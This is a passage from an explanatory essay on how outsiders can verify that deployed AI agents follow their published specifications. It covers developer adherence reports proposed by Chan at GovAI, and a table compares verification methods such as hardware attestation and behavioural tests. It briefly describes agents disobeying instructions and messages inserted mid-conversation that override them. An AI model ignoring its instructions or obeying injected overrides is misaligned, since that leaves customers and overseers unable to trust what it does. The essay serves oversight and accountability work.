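A breach doesn't show whether the published text was false or the agent disobeyed it. Suppose the shop's page states that its agent will tell customers where to complain about how the shop uses their data, and in three of 149 tests it doesn't. The instruction may be missing from the prompt, in which case the agent usually gives the information only because of its training. The instruction may be in the prompt but sometimes ignored by the model. Or a message inserted during the conversation may have overridden it. A failure in every test would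 point towards missing text, and an occasional one towards disobedience, but neither pattern is proof. Attestation would help, because a tester who knew the agent had loaded the instruction could rule out missing text.

Passing every test doesn't prove that the text is genuine either. An agent that never insults anyone may have no instruction about insults.

### Reporting on adherence

Developers know much more about their own models than outside testers can learn. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes that developers report two kinds of evidence about whether their models follow their specifications.

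Behavioural evidence shows what the model does. Chan wants developers to publish a test result for every behaviour in the specification, or explain why there isn't one. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, covers destructive actions but doesn't clearly test whether the model pauses for approval when it should. Chan also wants developers to publish results from use after release and keep a public list of serious violations and how they responded to each.

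Process evidence concerns what the company does. The company could name the employee responsible for adherence, state whether staff can report serious violations, and describe how it prevents unauthorised changes to the system prompt. Chan notes that xAI's risk framework of August 2025 left out that last item, which is remarkable after the events of February and May. A company could also announce plans to use hardware attestation to show that its live prompt matches the published one. Chan expects this to reduce performance somewhat, so companies may be more willing to do it if they know others will.

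Chan acknowledges the limits. Outsiders may be unable to check that a company follows the processes it describes, and the company may misreport its results or make honest mistakes. The numbers are hard to interpret, since a score of 95% might reflect a lack of effort or a difficult rule, and two developers may test the same rule in different ways. Some of the most important details are commercially sensitive or would help attackers if published. A company is also unlikely to publish an instruction it is ashamed of, so perfect adherence to the published text wouldn't rule out something like WhatsApp's regulator ban.

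Pressure to report good scores might even make specifications worse, because companies could make their rules vaguer or drop the difficult ones. For example, a company could replace "Tell customers they can complain to a data-protection authority", which is easy to fail, with "Be helpful about complaints". The vaguer rule is almost impossible to fail, and customers would learn almost nothing from it.

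Chan suggests that companies building on a model might also publish specifications and evidence, which could be more useful than the developer's. A camera shop could do this without an enclave. Besides keeping dated versions of its rules, it could publish commitments to its two secret thresholds and pay someone to run a few hundred test conversations after every major change. Its policy engine returns a version number with each decision. The number is only a label, but a customer can ask a mediator to check it against the right commitment.

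| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public change log | What text the company published, and how it changed | Whether the system loaded that text, whether anything is missing, and sometimes the true dates |
| Hash commitment | That the company had a particular text by a certain date | Whether the system ever loaded it |
| Hardware attestation | That a particular program, and the prompt if the program records it, was loaded for a particular answer | Whether the model followed the prompt, and what happened outside the enclave |
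| Zero-knowledge proof | That a decision follows from a committed rule and committed facts | Whether the facts are true and the rule is fair |
| Signed action record | What the agent did through the recorded tools, if the recording software is honest | Actions that bypassed the software, and rules that need judgement |
| Behavioural tests | That breaches happen, or are probably rare in the situations tested | Whether a breach came from false text or disobedience, and what happens in untested situations |
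| Developer's adherence report | What the developer is willing to state publicly about its results and processes | Whether the statements are accurate and comparable with other developers' |
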